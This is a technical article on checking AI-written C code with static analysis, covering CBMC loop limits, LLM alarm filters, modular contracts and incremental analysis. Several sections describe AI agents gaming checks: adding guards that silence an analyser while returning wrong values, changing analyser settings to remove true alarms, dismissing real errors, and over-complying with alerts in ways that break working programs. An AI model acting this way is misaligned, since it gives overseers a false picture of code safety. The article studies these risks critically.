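CBMC can check whether its loop limits were high enough by using an unwinding assertion, which fails if an execution could continue looping past the limit. If the loop in `process_record` used `i < n`, with `n` at most 10, it would run at most ten times, and a limit of 11 would let CBMC confirm that the loop always ends. The result would cover every execution that the environment model allows, without an invariant.

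Without that check, or if it fails, the result covers only executions that stay within the limits. Abstract interpretation has no such restriction. AutoSOUP, by design, accepts loops that CBMC has cut short if its model classifies further passes as irrelevant to memory safety, so its guarantee covers only executions within the chosen loop limits.

For example, one FreeRTOS function uses a loop to read the options in a network packet. The project's own proof sets a limit of 41 for this loop, while AutoSOUP kept it at 2 because no memory access seemed to depend on more passes. Amusuo and colleagues could not explain the higher limit. It is probably 41 because the options in a TCP packet take up at most 40 bytes, so that limit is enough to cover every packet and confirm that the loop ends. With a limit of 2, the proof relies on the model's judgement for longer lists of options.

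Many handwritten bounded proofs pass the check. All 24 projects that Kolyakov and colleagues studied use unwinding assertions, and only two of the 2,005 checks failed solely because of an unwinding assertion. Yet among harnesses that set a limit, the median of the highest limit was only 2. Some of these functions may have only short loops. Others may pass because the harness assumes short inputs, such as messages of at most ten bytes. In that case, the proof covers the product only if every caller keeps to the assumption.

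CBMC also misses some overflows within its limits. It doesn't report a write that runs past the end of one field in a structure but stays inside the structure. Two of the vulnerabilities AutoSOUP missed were of this kind. AutoSOUP also excludes programs in which several tasks share memory. Its harness calls the target function once, whereas Bosch's driver covers any sequence of calls.

A passing set of unit proofs may also leave most of a project unchecked. Kolyakov and colleagues found that each project's proofs together reached between 1 and 264 functions, although the largest project had 12,570. Coverage was often almost complete in small libraries but much lower in large projects.

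The test programs in *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) include VibeOS, an operating system with 15,000 lines of C, and a C compiler with about 50,000 lines of Rust, both written largely with language models. The evaluation compares verification tools, so it does not show whether AI-written code is harder to check than human-written code.

### When a bounded proof is the better purchase

A bounded proof adds little for a C module on which Astrée raises few alarms. In Bosch's three car systems, Astrée typically took under a minute per module and covered loops of any length, while AutoSOUP needs over two hours to write a proof for a 126-line component.

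The choice is different for code with linked lists, which cause trouble for both Eva and WP. In the handwritten unit proofs, a limit of 2 or 3 was enough to reach the code in all 18 linked-list loops that needed a custom limit. Such a proof covers only short lists, but a developer may prefer it to hundreds of false alarms or no proof at all.

Bounded proofs also suit a team that wants to find exploitable errors and does not need a certificate. If an agent has just written a parser for network messages, $24 per thousand lines plus the review time is a reasonable price for a method that exposed two thirds of the known vulnerabilities. The team can keep the proof and rerun it cheaply. Tuttle reports in *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code* that more than 20 AWS developers wrote over 800 memory-safety proofs, and that AWS ran up to 6,000 proof checks a day on proposed code changes.

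If every loop has a small fixed limit, the team may be able to avoid a weaker guarantee by requiring the unwinding assertions to pass and checking every assumption about callers, for example by turning each one into a contract. The team could instruct the agent to write such loops. For a braking controller with longer loops or several interacting tasks, the buyer needs a sound analysis. Amusuo and colleagues do not offer AutoSOUP as a replacement for the stronger methods used in safety certification.

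## Can alarms be closed without breaking the proof?

Even with every contract in place, Astrée raised between 12 and 173 alarms in each of Bosch's three car systems. A module's proof is incomplete until someone settles all of its alarms. They can settle an alarm by changing the code, adding a contract that the analyser checks elsewhere, making the analyser more precise, or judging the alarm false and dismissing it. Dismissal usually takes the least work, but it makes the proof depend on a judgement that no tool has checked.

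### Four ways to close one alarm

The function below looks up a setting for one of eight switch positions.

```c
int gain[8];

/// [[ requires: pos >= 0 && pos <= 7 ]]
int read_gain(int ready, int pos) {
    int i = -1;                    /* no position yet */
    if (ready) i = pos;
    /* other work */
    if (ready) return gain[i];     /* alarm: i may be -1 */
    return 0;
}
```

After the first `if`, `i` lies in [0, 7] when the switch is ready and is −1 otherwise, so the analyser joins the two cases into [−1, 7]. The second `if` ensures that `ready` is not zero, but intervals do not record that `i` must then have come from `pos`. The analyser therefore reports a possible access to `gain[-1]`.

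The alarm is false if the other work does not change `ready`, but true if the other work waits for the switch and then sets `ready` to 1. In that second case, a call that began with `ready` at 0 reaches the array with `i` still at −1. The table shows what happens then for each of the four ways a developer could have closed the alarm.

| Way to close the alarm | In this function | If the other work sets `ready` to 1 |
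|---|---|---|
| Change the code | test `i >= 0` before the access | the test prevents the bad access |
| Add a contract | require `ready != 0` | the analyser reports any caller that might pass 0 |
| Raise the precision | analyse the ready and not-ready cases separately | the analyser still raises the alarm |
| Dismiss the alarm | mark it as false | the program reads outside the array without warning |

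Wrongly dismissing an alarm can also hide other errors, because the analyser continues with `i` in [0, 7] and raises no alarm if the program uses `i` as an index again.

The analyser can check the range of `pos` at every call inside the program, but not at the physical switch that supplies the value. The range at the switch is therefore also a judgement, even though it looks like a contract.

### Language models as alarm filters

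Most research on language models and alarms concerns dismissal. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis*, present a filter called LLM4PFA. It takes a warning from a bug finder, such as one about a pointer that becomes null in one function and is used in another, and tries to show that no execution can get from the first place to the second:

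1. A conventional program analysis collects the conditions that an execution must meet on the way.
2. A language model works out which values the variables in those conditions can have. It can look up the code of other functions when it needs to.
3. The model translates the conditions into a formula for the solver Z3. If no values satisfy the formula, the filter discards the warning.

In `read_gain`, a bad access requires `ready` to be zero at the first test and nonzero at the second. If nothing changes `ready` in between, the formula is

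(ready = 0) ∧ (ready ≠ 0),

which has no solution, so the filter discards the warning. Du and colleagues show a false alarm of the same kind from the Linux kernel, where two flags are true only if a pointer is not null.

Using a solver does not make the filter sound, because the model writes the formula. If the model overlooks a line that sets `ready` to 1, Z3 correctly solves a formula that does not match the code.

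The researchers tested the filter on 364 warnings that three bug finders raised in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Libav. People had judged 45 of these warnings to be real errors. The filter removed 72% of the false alarms about null pointers, 86% of those about buffer overflows and 96% of those about use-after-free. It also wrongly discarded 3 of the 45 real errors. All 45 involved null pointers, so the test could not measure how many real buffer overflows or use-after-free errors the filter would discard.

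Some of the same researchers later tried LLM4PFA at Tencent on 433 warnings about null pointers, array bounds and division by zero, of which 105 were real errors. Du and colleagues found that, across four models, it removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but kept only 75% to 88% of the real errors. It wrongly dismissed about 13 of them with Claude Opus 4 and about 26 with GPT-4o. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

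Without the conventional analysis and the solver, the models were much worse at recognising false alarms. When asked only to reason step by step, Claude Opus 4 kept 94% of the real errors but removed just 25% of the false alarms.

Even the good results may not carry over to a sound analyser. Du and colleagues note that most of the Tencent warnings involved short pieces of code. The functions in the cases that every method got wrong were on average 96 lines longer than usual and had 21 more conditional statements. Astrée settles many simple cases by itself, so its remaining alarms may be harder for a model than a bug finder's. But module-level analysis keeps call chains short, which should help. Neither study looked separately at AI-written code.

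High scores for alarm filters have misled researchers before. In *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, Kang, Aw and Lo (2022) re-examined machine-learning filters that had seemed almost perfect. Some of the filters' inputs contained the right answers, and many test warnings also appeared in the training data. For one project, removing the duplicates cut the test set from 1,115 warnings to 21. With both flaws corrected, the filters did little better than a rule that treats every warning as worth fixing.

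Accuracy can also be misleading. One older filter in the Tencent study labelled every warning as false and was still 76% accurate, because 76% of the warnings were false.

### What a filter would do to 600 alarms

Suppose agents' code produces 600 alarms in a week, of which 60 are real and 540 false. A filter removes 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones. The number left to read is

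540 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.95 = 54 + 57 = 111.

The table applies the rates from Tencent to the same 600 alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, the filter reduces the reading time from 100 hours to 18.5, but it also discards three real errors.

| Filter | False alarms removed | Real errors kept | Alarms left to read | Real errors discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 95% | 111 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, step-by-step prompt | 25% | 94% | 461 | 4 |
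| LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% | 85 | 7 |
| LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | 98% | 75% | 56 | 15 |

A team that only wants to find bugs might accept any of these except the second, which saves little work. But wrongly dismissing even one alarm invalidates a proof.

The filter in the example is right about 486 of the 489 alarms it discards, or 99.4%. Yet if it judges each real alarm independently, the chance that it keeps all 60 is only

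0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A method for closing alarms would have to keep about 99.9% of the real ones to have a 95% chance of losing none. Showing this with 95% confidence would take a test with about 3,500 real errors and no misses. The Tencent study had 105 real errors, and the earlier study had 45.

It is safer to have the model explain the alarms and let people decide which to dismiss. According to Du and colleagues, explanations cut the time to check a warning at Tencent from about ten minutes to three, and helped even when they were partly wrong. At three minutes each, reading all 600 alarms would take 30 hours. That is 11.5 hours more than spending ten minutes on each of the 111 alarms that the filter left, but a person would read every alarm. The three-minute figure needs a better test, because a persuasive but wrong explanation could lead a hurried reviewer to dismiss a real error, and the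 study does not report how often that happened.

The model can also write its reason for dismissing an alarm as a contract that the analyser can check. For example, if the reason for dismissing the alarm in `read_gain` is that "every caller waits until the switch is ready", the model can write the contract `ready != 0`, and the analyser then checks it at every call. This works for any reason that the contract language can express, and agents can already write many such contracts. A person must still check reasons about hardware, or about relations that the language cannot describe.

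### Letting a model choose the precision

A model can reduce false alarms without dismissing any, by choosing how the analyser groups the values it computes. Wei, Zhang and Urban (2025), in *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis*, give the example of a function that returns its argument. A program calls it first with 1 and then with 2. If the analyser keeps one set of values for the argument, that set becomes {1, 2}, and each call appears to return either 1 or 2. Keeping a separate set for each call makes both results exact.

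Separating every case would be too slow, so someone has to decide where separation is worthwhile. Wei and colleagues use a language model for this. At each step, their analyser, llmaam, queries the model for which details to use in determining whether to store values together or apart. The analysis is sound whatever the model returns, as long as the number of possible storage places is finite. Merging too many values can add impossible executions to the result, but the result still includes every possible execution.

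They tried this with the small model GPT-4o-mini on four very short programs. On one of them, the best fixed strategy produced a graph with 203 states, and three runs with the model produced 133, 153 and 272. Fewer states mean fewer impossible executions, so the third run was worse than the fixed strategy. The model's choices are therefore not reliable, but a bad choice only reduced precision.

*ABSINT-AI* applies the same principle to JavaScript objects. A program can create any number of objects as it runs, so an analyser has to describe many of them with one summary. A common rule is to merge all objects that the same line creates:

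```javascript
function box(v) { return { value: v }; }

const user  = box({ name: "Ada" });
const empty = box(null);
print(user.value.name);            // false alarm
```

Both objects come from the line in `box`. After merging them, the analyser concludes that `user.value` might be null and raises a false alarm. With separate summaries, it would determine that only `empty.value` is null.

In *AbsInt-AI* (Wang, 2025), a language model chooses how to summarise each object, using clues such as variable names and how the program accesses the object. The model can choose only from the options it is offered and cannot edit the values the analyser has computed, so the analysis remains sound. Compared with analysers that use one fixed rule, *AbsInt-AI* reduced false positives by up to 34% when finding accesses to null or undefined values. It did 25% better when the model could interact with the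 analysis than when it had to predict the right summaries directly.

If a method like this removed 34% of the 540 false alarms in the earlier example, people would still have 416 alarms to read, nearly four times as many as the filter leaves, but these would include all 60 real errors. The 34% is the best result, not the average, and nobody has shown that the gain carries over to embedded C.

Astrée has settings that a model could choose in the same way. Wei and colleagues name two kinds. One controls which variables the analyser groups together, as Astrée does for octagons. The other controls which cases it analyses separately, as the Airbus engineers had it do for the positions in their interpolation tables. An agent could try a setting, rerun the analyser and keep the setting if alarms disappear, although more precise settings would slow each run.

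However, the agent must not be able to change every setting. Some settings state the proof's assumptions, such as the range of an input, and others turn off checks for whole classes of error. An agent could use either kind to remove a true alarm. A company that automates tuning should therefore let the agent change only the settings that affect precision, and treat any change to an assumption as a dismissal.

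### Judgements that no tool can check

Some alarms depend on facts outside the code, such as the number of positions on a switch or the behaviour of a library supplied without source code. A language model can read the data sheet or the documentation, but no solver can confirm its interpretation. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to organise such judgements so that a person can inspect them.

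The method divides a question into small claims and gives each claim two ratings, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against. Each rating is absent, weak or strong. When an agent finds new evidence, the method combines it with the old by keeping the higher rating on each side:

(weak, absent) ⊔ (absent, strong) = (weak, strong).

This is a join, like the one that merges intervals, but it applies to evidence rather than program values. Each rating can rise at most twice, so the ratings eventually stop changing.

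In Mitchell and Wang's example, a program handles money transfers with a parser and a signature checker whose source code is unavailable. The agent first looks broadly at the parser's documentation and finds weak evidence that the parser is safe. It then reads the program's own code and finds that the program uses the parsed data without checking it. This makes a particular kind of attack relevant, so the agent returns to the parser with a narrower question and finds strong evidence against it. The rating becomes (weak, strong), and the method keeps a record of the evidence on both sides and the documents it came from. A yes-or-no answer from a model would not show that it had found conflicting evidence.

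The result is not a proof, because a "strong" rating only records a model's assessment of the documents it found, whereas an interval covers every value a variable can have. If the model missed a document, the method does not guarantee that a later step will correct the rating. Mitchell and Wang have not yet built or tested the system.

For the switch in `read_gain`, such a record could show that the data sheet lists eight positions and indicate whether any document mentions a fault that produces a ninth value. An engineer could use this evidence to decide whether to accept the range, though the proof would still depend on the range being right.

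### When the model obeys the analyser

Changing the code to close an alarm keeps the proof but may damage the program in other ways. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured this on AI-written Python. They used Semgrep and Bandit, which find security bugs, so the results apply only indirectly to runtime errors and sound analysis. In their Steering method, Semgrep runs after each line the model writes. When it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue.

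The models often acted on alerts that they should have ignored. In one set of tasks, the program had to be a server that accepts connections from other machines, which a Semgrep rule flags because it can expose a server by accident. The prompt told the models to follow the advice only if it did not conflict with the task. But in 79 of 83 cases where the program had worked without Steering, they removed the required setting, and the server could no longer receive outside connections. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. Developers tend to ignore false alarms, which at least leaves working code unchanged.

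Fewer alerts also turned out to be a poor sign of better code. On tasks chosen because they tend to trigger alerts, Steering had these effects on programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models:

| Share of programs that | Without Steering | With Steering |
|---|---|---|
| work | 96.3% | 82.2% |
| work and raise no alerts | 10.0% | 57.1% |
| work and are secure | 52.5% | 64.4% |

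The analysers' own results suggest an improvement of 47 percentage points, but a separate security assessment found only 12. Testing four ways of passing alerts to the three models gave 12 comparisons. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all of them, but the share of working and secure programs rose significantly in only two. Another language model made the separate assessment, which is uncertain because two human experts agreed on only 66% of a sample of 50 programs.

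The outcome also depended on the kind of fix. Replacing an XML parser with a safer one is a local change, and it helped more often than it harmed for two of the three models. Removing a call that executes text as code usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash handled this well, while the two older Qwen2.5 models often broke the program.

A conflict like the one over the server is less likely with runtime errors, because no task requires a program to divide by zero. But an agent that tries to fix every alarm would still change a lot of correct code, since most alarms in Bosch's shared library required no change. Lunghi and colleagues suggest requiring the model to either fix the code or justify leaving it alone. With a sound analyser, the justification could be a contract that the analyser then checks.

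The models in this study wrote single programs and could not run tests. A coding agent with a good test suite would notice some of the damage. But it might miss the server's changed setting if the tests run on the same machine as the server.

### Guards that hide a mistake

The most obvious way for an agent to close the alarm in `read_gain` is to add a test, often called a guard:

```c
if (ready && i >= 0) return gain[i];
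return 0;
```

The analyser can now prove the access safe. If the other work never changes `ready`, the guard is merely unnecessary. But if that work waits for the switch and sets `ready` to 1, the function returns 0 although `pos` contains a valid position. The right fix is to set `i` after the wait. The analyser accepts both the guarded version and the correct one, since both are free of runtime errors.

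The guard has replaced an out-of-bounds read with a wrong answer. In a braking controller, a gain of 0 might mean the brakes do nothing. The guard also removed the alarm, which had pointed to the line where the mistake took effect. No study seems to have counted how often agents do this. The closest figures come from Lunghi and colleagues, who found that on the tasks chosen to trigger alerts, the alert disappeared but the working program stayed insecure in 8.6% to 12.1% of cases. These are upper limits, because the remaining weakness may have been unrelated to the alert.

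An agent rewarded for fewer alarms may learn to satisfy the analyser without improving the code.

Two precautions would make such mistakes easier to find. When the guard fails, the function can report an error instead of returning a plausible number, so a test that reaches that branch fails. A bounded model checker can search for an input that makes the guard fail. For `read_gain`, it would find a call where `ready` is 0, and the developer could see that `i` was never updated. If it finds no such input and its loop limits were high enough, the guard is redundant under the assumptions of the check.

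Reviewers should treat the failing branch of each new guard as a design decision, because the analyser cannot show whether 0 is an acceptable result.

### What safety rules ask for

In safety-critical projects, developers cannot simply delete false alarms. *Abstract Interpretation vs Agentic AI* (2026), a blog post by AdaCore, which sells analysis tools, states that false positives "need to be assessed and documented". It calls them a workload problem and not a safety issue, which is true of alarms that really are false. But dismissing a real error as a false alarm can leave a dangerous fault in the product.

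AdaCore recommends that developers run static analysis on every change, use a language model to interpret the results and suggest fixes, and review those fixes themselves. It opposes relying on the model alone in a process for safety-critical software. A company can qualify an analyser for such a process by establishing how the tool works, how it fails and when to trust its output. AdaCore argues that a language model is too unpredictable to qualify this way. Letting a model dismiss alarms without human review would raise the same problem, even if the analyser were fully qualified.

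MISRA (2020), from the organisation behind the MISRA coding rules, covers investigating messages from analysis tools and recording the justification for a deviation, which is a deliberate breach of a rule. Perforce, which sells a MISRA checker, explains that the document is meant to give buyers and suppliers of software the same understanding of compliance. A developer who records a deviation admits that the code breaks a rule and argues that this is acceptable, whereas one who dismisses an alarm claims that the reported problem does not exist. A dismissal record that says only "false positive" gives a later reviewer nothing to verify. For `read_gain`, a useful record would state that nothing changes `ready` between the two tests and name the person who checked this.

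MISRA has long relaxed some of its rules for code from conventional generators such as Simulink, and MISRA (2025) introduces separate guidelines for automatic code generation. In eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Jill Britton of Perforce describes such code as "never read or modified by a human". A rule against easily confused names, such as those that differ only in the letter O and the digit 0, serves little purpose for code that people don't read.

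Code from an agent could fit that description if nobody reads it. But according to Parasoft, another vendor of testing tools, MISRA holds code from language models to the same standards as human-written code, because language models lack the deterministic guarantees of conventional generators. Parasoft lists static analysis, peer review and unit testing as mandatory for such code. By that account, a team still needs peer review after completing a module proof, and the reviewers should see the dismissed alarms along with the code.

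## Does a module proof survive integration and later changes?

A module's proof relies on contracts, and the inferred contracts describe how other modules behaved when the framework last analysed them. An edit elsewhere can make an inferred contract false even if the proved code hasn't changed. The more often agents edit the neighbouring modules, the sooner this is likely to happen.

### A new caller for a proved function

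Suppose two modules call `get_entry`, the earlier table lookup that does not check its index:

```c
/* module T */
int table[10];
int get_entry(int i) { return table[i]; }

/* module A: gear lies between 0 and 5 */
ratio = get_entry(gear);

/* module B: mode lies between 0 and 5 */
limit = get_entry(mode + 4);
```

Module A passes 0 to 5 and module B passes 4 to 9. Bosch's framework joins the two ranges,

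[0, 5] ⊔ [4, 9] = [0, 9],

and uses the result as the precondition of `get_entry`. Astrée can then prove the table access safe. The proof is correct, but it covers only callers that pass 0 to 9.

An agent now adds module C, which calls `get_entry(12)`. If the framework enforces the old range, the stub for `get_entry` checks the argument, and Astrée raises an alarm at the faulty call in module C. If the framework infers the range again, it gets [0, 9] ⊔ [12, 12] = [0, 12]. The call in module C then satisfies the contract, and Astrée raises the alarm at `table[i]` in module T instead, but only when someone reanalyses module T, which nobody has edited. Until then, neither module shows an alarm, although the program reads outside the table.

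The Bosch framework might raise the alarm in one analysis and not in the next. When the agent first analyses module C, the stub still has the range 0 to 9, so Astrée raises the alarm. The framework then updates its database with the values that module C passes. If it records the 12 before the check discards it, a second analysis uses the range 0 to 12 and raises no alarm, although nobody has fixed anything. An agent that reruns the analyser after every edit could easily treat its last edit as the fix. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues do not specify whether the framework records the values before or after the check.

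A team can avoid the problem by writing the range down as a supplied contract, which the framework never replaces with an inferred one. It is better to take the range from the code of `get_entry` than from the values callers happen to pass. If module A were the only caller, the inferred range would be 0 to 5, and a fixed copy of it would cause a false alarm at a new caller that passes 7.

Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues note that their framework could also use necessary preconditions, which another method derives from a function's code. These exclude only inputs that are certain to cause an error, which for `get_entry` are all those outside 0 to 9. In other functions, some of the remaining inputs may still cause errors, so Erhard and colleagues describe the method as unsound on its own. The function's own analysis would have to report those errors.

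Return values cause the same problem in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, `foo` divides by the result of `bar`, which is never less than 1. If an agent edits `bar` so that it can return 0 and the contract is enforced, the analyser reports an alarm in `bar`, next to the edit. If the contract is instead inferred again from the edited code, the alarm appears in `foo`, possibly in another team's module, and only after someone reanalyses `foo`.

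### Between two nightly runs

Bosch accepts that contracts are sometimes out of date. While developers work on a module, the framework analyses only that module and takes the latest results for the others from a shared database. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues consider this sufficient for immediate problems. A regular full run, for example in a nightly build, then analyses all modules until the contracts stop changing. If a daytime analysis raises no alarms, the module is therefore safe provided its neighbours still behave as the database describes.

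Analysing every module of the two-million-line control software took 12 hours. If a run of that length starts at 8 p.m. each night, a change made at 8:01 p.m. waits for the next night's run, and the result arrives about 36 hours after the change. More machines would shorten the run, but several rounds of inference could lengthen it.

Bosch gives no figures on how often contracts go out of date, and nobody seems to have measured this for agents. Suppose a module relies on ten contracts, and a day's work changes 4% of all contracts in the system. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is out of date by the evening is

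1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34.

A proof can still hold after a contract it relied on becomes outdated. Let Old be the set of values that the contract allowed when the framework proved the other modules, and New the set that the framework finds after the edit. If New ⊆ Old, every proof that relied on the contract still holds. For example, if a function used to return 1 to 50 and now returns 1 to 40, its callers' proofs still hold. If it now returns 0 to 50, the framework should reanalyse every module that relied on the old range and apply the same test to their results. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) describes a verifier with a similar stopping rule, which checks after a change whether the stored summaries of the affected functions still cover their behaviour and stops if they do.

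Analysing the control software's 3,000 files took 12 hours, or about 14 seconds per file. At that rate, reanalysing ten dependent files after a contract change would take less than three minutes, so an agent could wait for the result. If 1,000 files used the changed variable, reanalysis would take four hours. It seems sensible to give such widely used variables fixed ranges and require a person's approval to widen them.

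Reanalysing dependent modules can still miss an error if two agents work on separate copies of the code. Suppose one agent allows `bar` to return 0 and updates the contract. Another agent, whose copy still has the old contract, adds a division by the result of `bar`. Neither copy contains a division by zero, but the merged program does. VERDICT avoids this by sending the new contract to the agents for all calling functions. In an ordinary project, the framework would have to analyse the merged code before accepting it.

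### Reusing earlier results

Incremental analysis avoids reanalysing a whole program after a ten-line edit. It stores the results of each run and recomputes only those that the edit could affect. To do this, the analyser has to match the old program to the new one. If it treats an edited function as unchanged, it may keep results that are no longer true. *Increasing the Precision of IR Mapping for Incremental Dataflow Analysis* (2026) cites a proof that an analyser cannot safely transfer stored results without a correct match.

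Erhard and colleagues tested incremental analysis in Goblint. Razafintsialonina, Bühler and colleagues added it to Eva in *Reusing Caches and Invariants for Efficient and Sound Incremental Static Analysis* (2025). In *Demanded Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2021), Stein, Chang and Sridharan built an incremental prototype that computes results only when queried.

| | Goblint | Eva | Stein and colleagues' prototype |
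|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Zstd, 22,000 lines of C | three C programs, 7,000 to 28,000 lines | random programs in a subset of JavaScript |
| Edits | 183 real changes of at most 50 lines | 267 real versions | 3,000 random insertions, in nine trials |
| Result | about 2% of the full time for at least 75% of changes | 1.5 to 28 times as fast, 7.83 on average | 95% of answers within 1.2 seconds |

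The speeds for Eva come from *Incremental software verification for cybersecurity*, a summary by CEA-List, the institute that develops Frama-C. The goal is to finish an analysis in the time between two code changes.

**Goblint** first reanalyses the edited function on its own. If the function's result is unchanged, the results for its callers remain valid. Goblint cannot use this shortcut when the edit changes a function's header, for example by adding a parameter. A full analysis of Zstd, a compression program, took roughly 50 to 83 minutes, and 2% of that is 60 to 100 seconds.

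Repeated reuse can also make the results less precise. For example, a shared variable might start at 0 before a thread sets it to 1. If a developer changes the 1 to a 2, the variable can only be 0 or 2, but the incremental analysis adds the new value to the old ones and gets {0, 1, 2}. Goblint can discard the stored values of such a variable and collect them again, which takes longer. In one test, Goblint still reported an alarm after an edit had made the faulty access impossible, and the alarm disappeared only when Goblint collected the affected variables' values again. Without this step, an agent might conclude that a correct fix had failed and change the code again.

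Erhard and colleagues followed 17 sequences of changes and compared the final results with those of a full analysis. In 14 sequences, at most 5% of program points had less precise results. In two sequences, more than 60% did, in one case after only two reanalyses. *Handling Cyclic Reinforcement of Lattice Values* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which outdated values depend on themselves. Suppose a program contains `a = b` and `b = a`, both variables start at 0, and a third statement sets `a` to 5. After someone deletes that statement, a full analysis would find only 0, but an incremental analysis may keep 5 as a value of `a` because `b` might be 5, and as a value of `b` because `a` might be 5.

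Eva stores the values each function read and wrote. It can skip analysing a function's body if neither the function nor the values it reads have changed. Editing a function invalidates the stored results for that function and for every function that calls it, directly or indirectly, so a small change to a widely used function can invalidate most of the stored results. For some versions of the time-synchronisation program Chrony, so many results became invalid that the incremental analysis took longer than a full one, because it also had to load the old results and compare the two versions.

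Razafintsialonina and colleagues reduce this problem by also reusing the results for loops. In the earlier loop that counts `a` up to 100, a later analysis can start from the stored interval [0, 100] and needs only one round to confirm it. If a developer raises the limit to 200, the check fails and the analysis runs more rounds. If the developer lowers the limit to 50, the old interval still covers every possible value, so the result is sound, though the interval may be larger than necessary. For Chrony, reusing function results alone reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 1.8, and reusing loop results as well reduced it by a factor of 6.9.

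The incremental runs with both techniques needed 1.3 to 2 times as much memory, and the number of alarms changed by only about 1%. Eva raised an average of about 3,400 alarms per version of Chrony, so a complete proof would still take a lot of work after a fast run. The test included only versions that Eva could analyse with the existing annotations, so it left out edits that broke the setup. Those edits would probably have needed the most human work.

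**Stein and colleagues' prototype** marks all results that depend on an edit as outdated but recomputes one only when a query needs it. This could suit an agent checking whether a particular alarm has disappeared. Stein and colleagues proved that the prototype's answers match those of a full analysis, so they do not become less precise over time. But the random edits used to test it only inserted single statements, conditionals and loops, whereas agents also delete code, rename things and rewrite whole functions. *Interactive Abstract Interpretation with Demanded Summarization* (Stein, Chang and Sridharan, 2024) extended the method to recursive programs and tested it on some real edits, with promising results.

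None of these tests used edits by agents. Agents' pull requests tend to be larger than average, but an agent can run the analyser after each small step. The kind of edit probably matters more than its size. Incremental analysis saves the least time when an edit changes a function's header, a widely used function or a shared variable, and such edits are also likely to change interfaces. It saves the most time on edits inside one module, for which Bosch's typical runs already take less than a minute.

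Incremental analysis may therefore be more useful for integration analysis. If Goblint's 2% also applied to Bosch's three-day run, a typical reanalysis would take about an hour and a half. This is a guess, because Zstd has about a hundredth as much code as Bosch's software and the two tools check for different errors.

### Dividing one analysis among many machines

Distributed summary synthesis, which Beyer, Kettl and Lemberger developed, speeds up the analysis of a single large program. According to the seminar report by Ferrara and colleagues, it splits the program into blocks and analyses them in parallel. Each block sends the blocks that run after it the states they can start from, and sends the blocks before it the states that would lead to an error. A block can restart its analysis when it receives new information.

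For the table lookup, the message to earlier blocks would be that `i < 0` or `i > 9` leads to an error. The analysis of the block containing the call in module C would receive this condition and find that 12 meets it. The condition stays correct however many callers the agents add, because it comes from the table access and not from the existing callers. Bosch's framework passes on the values that modules produce, but the paper does not describe a message about the values that would cause an error.

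Beyer and colleagues built the method into CPAchecker, a verifier for C. It responded much faster when it used several processors, and in some cases it outperformed an established single-processor method. However, the method needs the code of every block, so it cannot replace contracts for modules that do not exist yet.

### What only the integrated system reveals

Bosch's driver never interrupts a function, but in a real controller one task can interrupt another:

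```c
/* task 1 */
if (divisor != 0)
    x = 1000 / divisor;

/* task 2, which may interrupt task 1 */
divisor = 0;
```

When the framework analyses the module with task 1, nothing changes `divisor` between the test and the division, so Astrée raises no alarm. In the finished product, task 2 can set `divisor` to 0 between those two steps. An invariant that gives the range of `divisor` does not help, because the analyser removes 0 from that range after the test. The engineer could tell the analyser that the variable may change at any time, but then it would disregard the test, and every guarded use of a shared variable could cause a false alarm.

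An integration analysis knows which tasks exist and which memory they share. Goblint records every access to shared data, together with the set of locks that the task certainly holds at that point. Let L₁ and L₂ be these sets for two accesses that could happen at the same time, at least one of them a write. If

L₁ ∩ L₂ = ∅,

no common lock keeps the accesses apart, and Goblint reports a possible data race. Goblint also records the order in which tasks acquire locks, to find cases where two tasks could wait for each other forever.

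Erhard and colleagues tried this on Chrony, taking the role of a developer. The first analysis took 4 minutes and 42 seconds and reported two races, both false alarms. They added an annotation about threads that had already finished, and 26 seconds later Goblint proved the program free of races. They then removed a lock that seemed unnecessary, and the proof failed. They added a lock for one particular data structure, and 16 seconds later the proof succeeded again. A coding agent could work the same way, but someone would have to check annotations like the one about finished threads, because the proof depends on them.

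Threads can also interfere through pointers, as when one thread redirects a pointer so that another can no longer reach memory it expected to use. Barbazo and Rival, whose work Ferrara and colleagues summarise in their report, are still developing an analysis for such cases that examines each thread separately. It uses rely-guarantee reasoning, in which each thread's proof includes a specification of the changes by other threads it can tolerate and the changes the thread itself may make. These specifications would be contracts between tasks, and might eventually allow some of this work to happen before integration.

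Integration also sets the configuration. Bosch's invariant for the cylinder counter refers to `NUM_CYL`, a constant that each project defines. If a team proves a module with `NUM_CYL` set to 4 and the product uses 8, the proof does not cover all the values the module must handle. The proof for Chrony holds only for its default configuration. A project with many variants therefore has to repeat the analysis for each relevant setting, or leave the setting unspecified and accept more alarms.

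Integration analysis can confirm contracts that the module proofs assumed. The real functions replace the stubs, and the real start-up code shows whether initialisation runs before the cyclic functions. The tool can keep the contracts as checks and report any that might fail. This works only for code the analysis reaches, which was between 65% and 84% of the code in Bosch's three car systems. Contracts about hardware remain assumptions.

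### What earlier analysis requires

In October 2025, 36 researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, to discuss sound analysis in modern software development. One group, led by Michael Schwarz, considered how to use abstract interpretation earlier in development. According to Ferrara and colleagues, the group saw incremental analysis as a key prerequisite. This view is not surprising, since Schwarz is one of Goblint's developers, but the long runs at Bosch support it.

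The group suggested keeping the results for several old versions, not just the latest. If one version causes a severe loss of precision, as in two of the Zstd sequences, the next analysis can start from an earlier version's results. It can also start from the results for whichever old version is most similar to the new one. This would suit agents that try several solutions in parallel or often undo their own changes.

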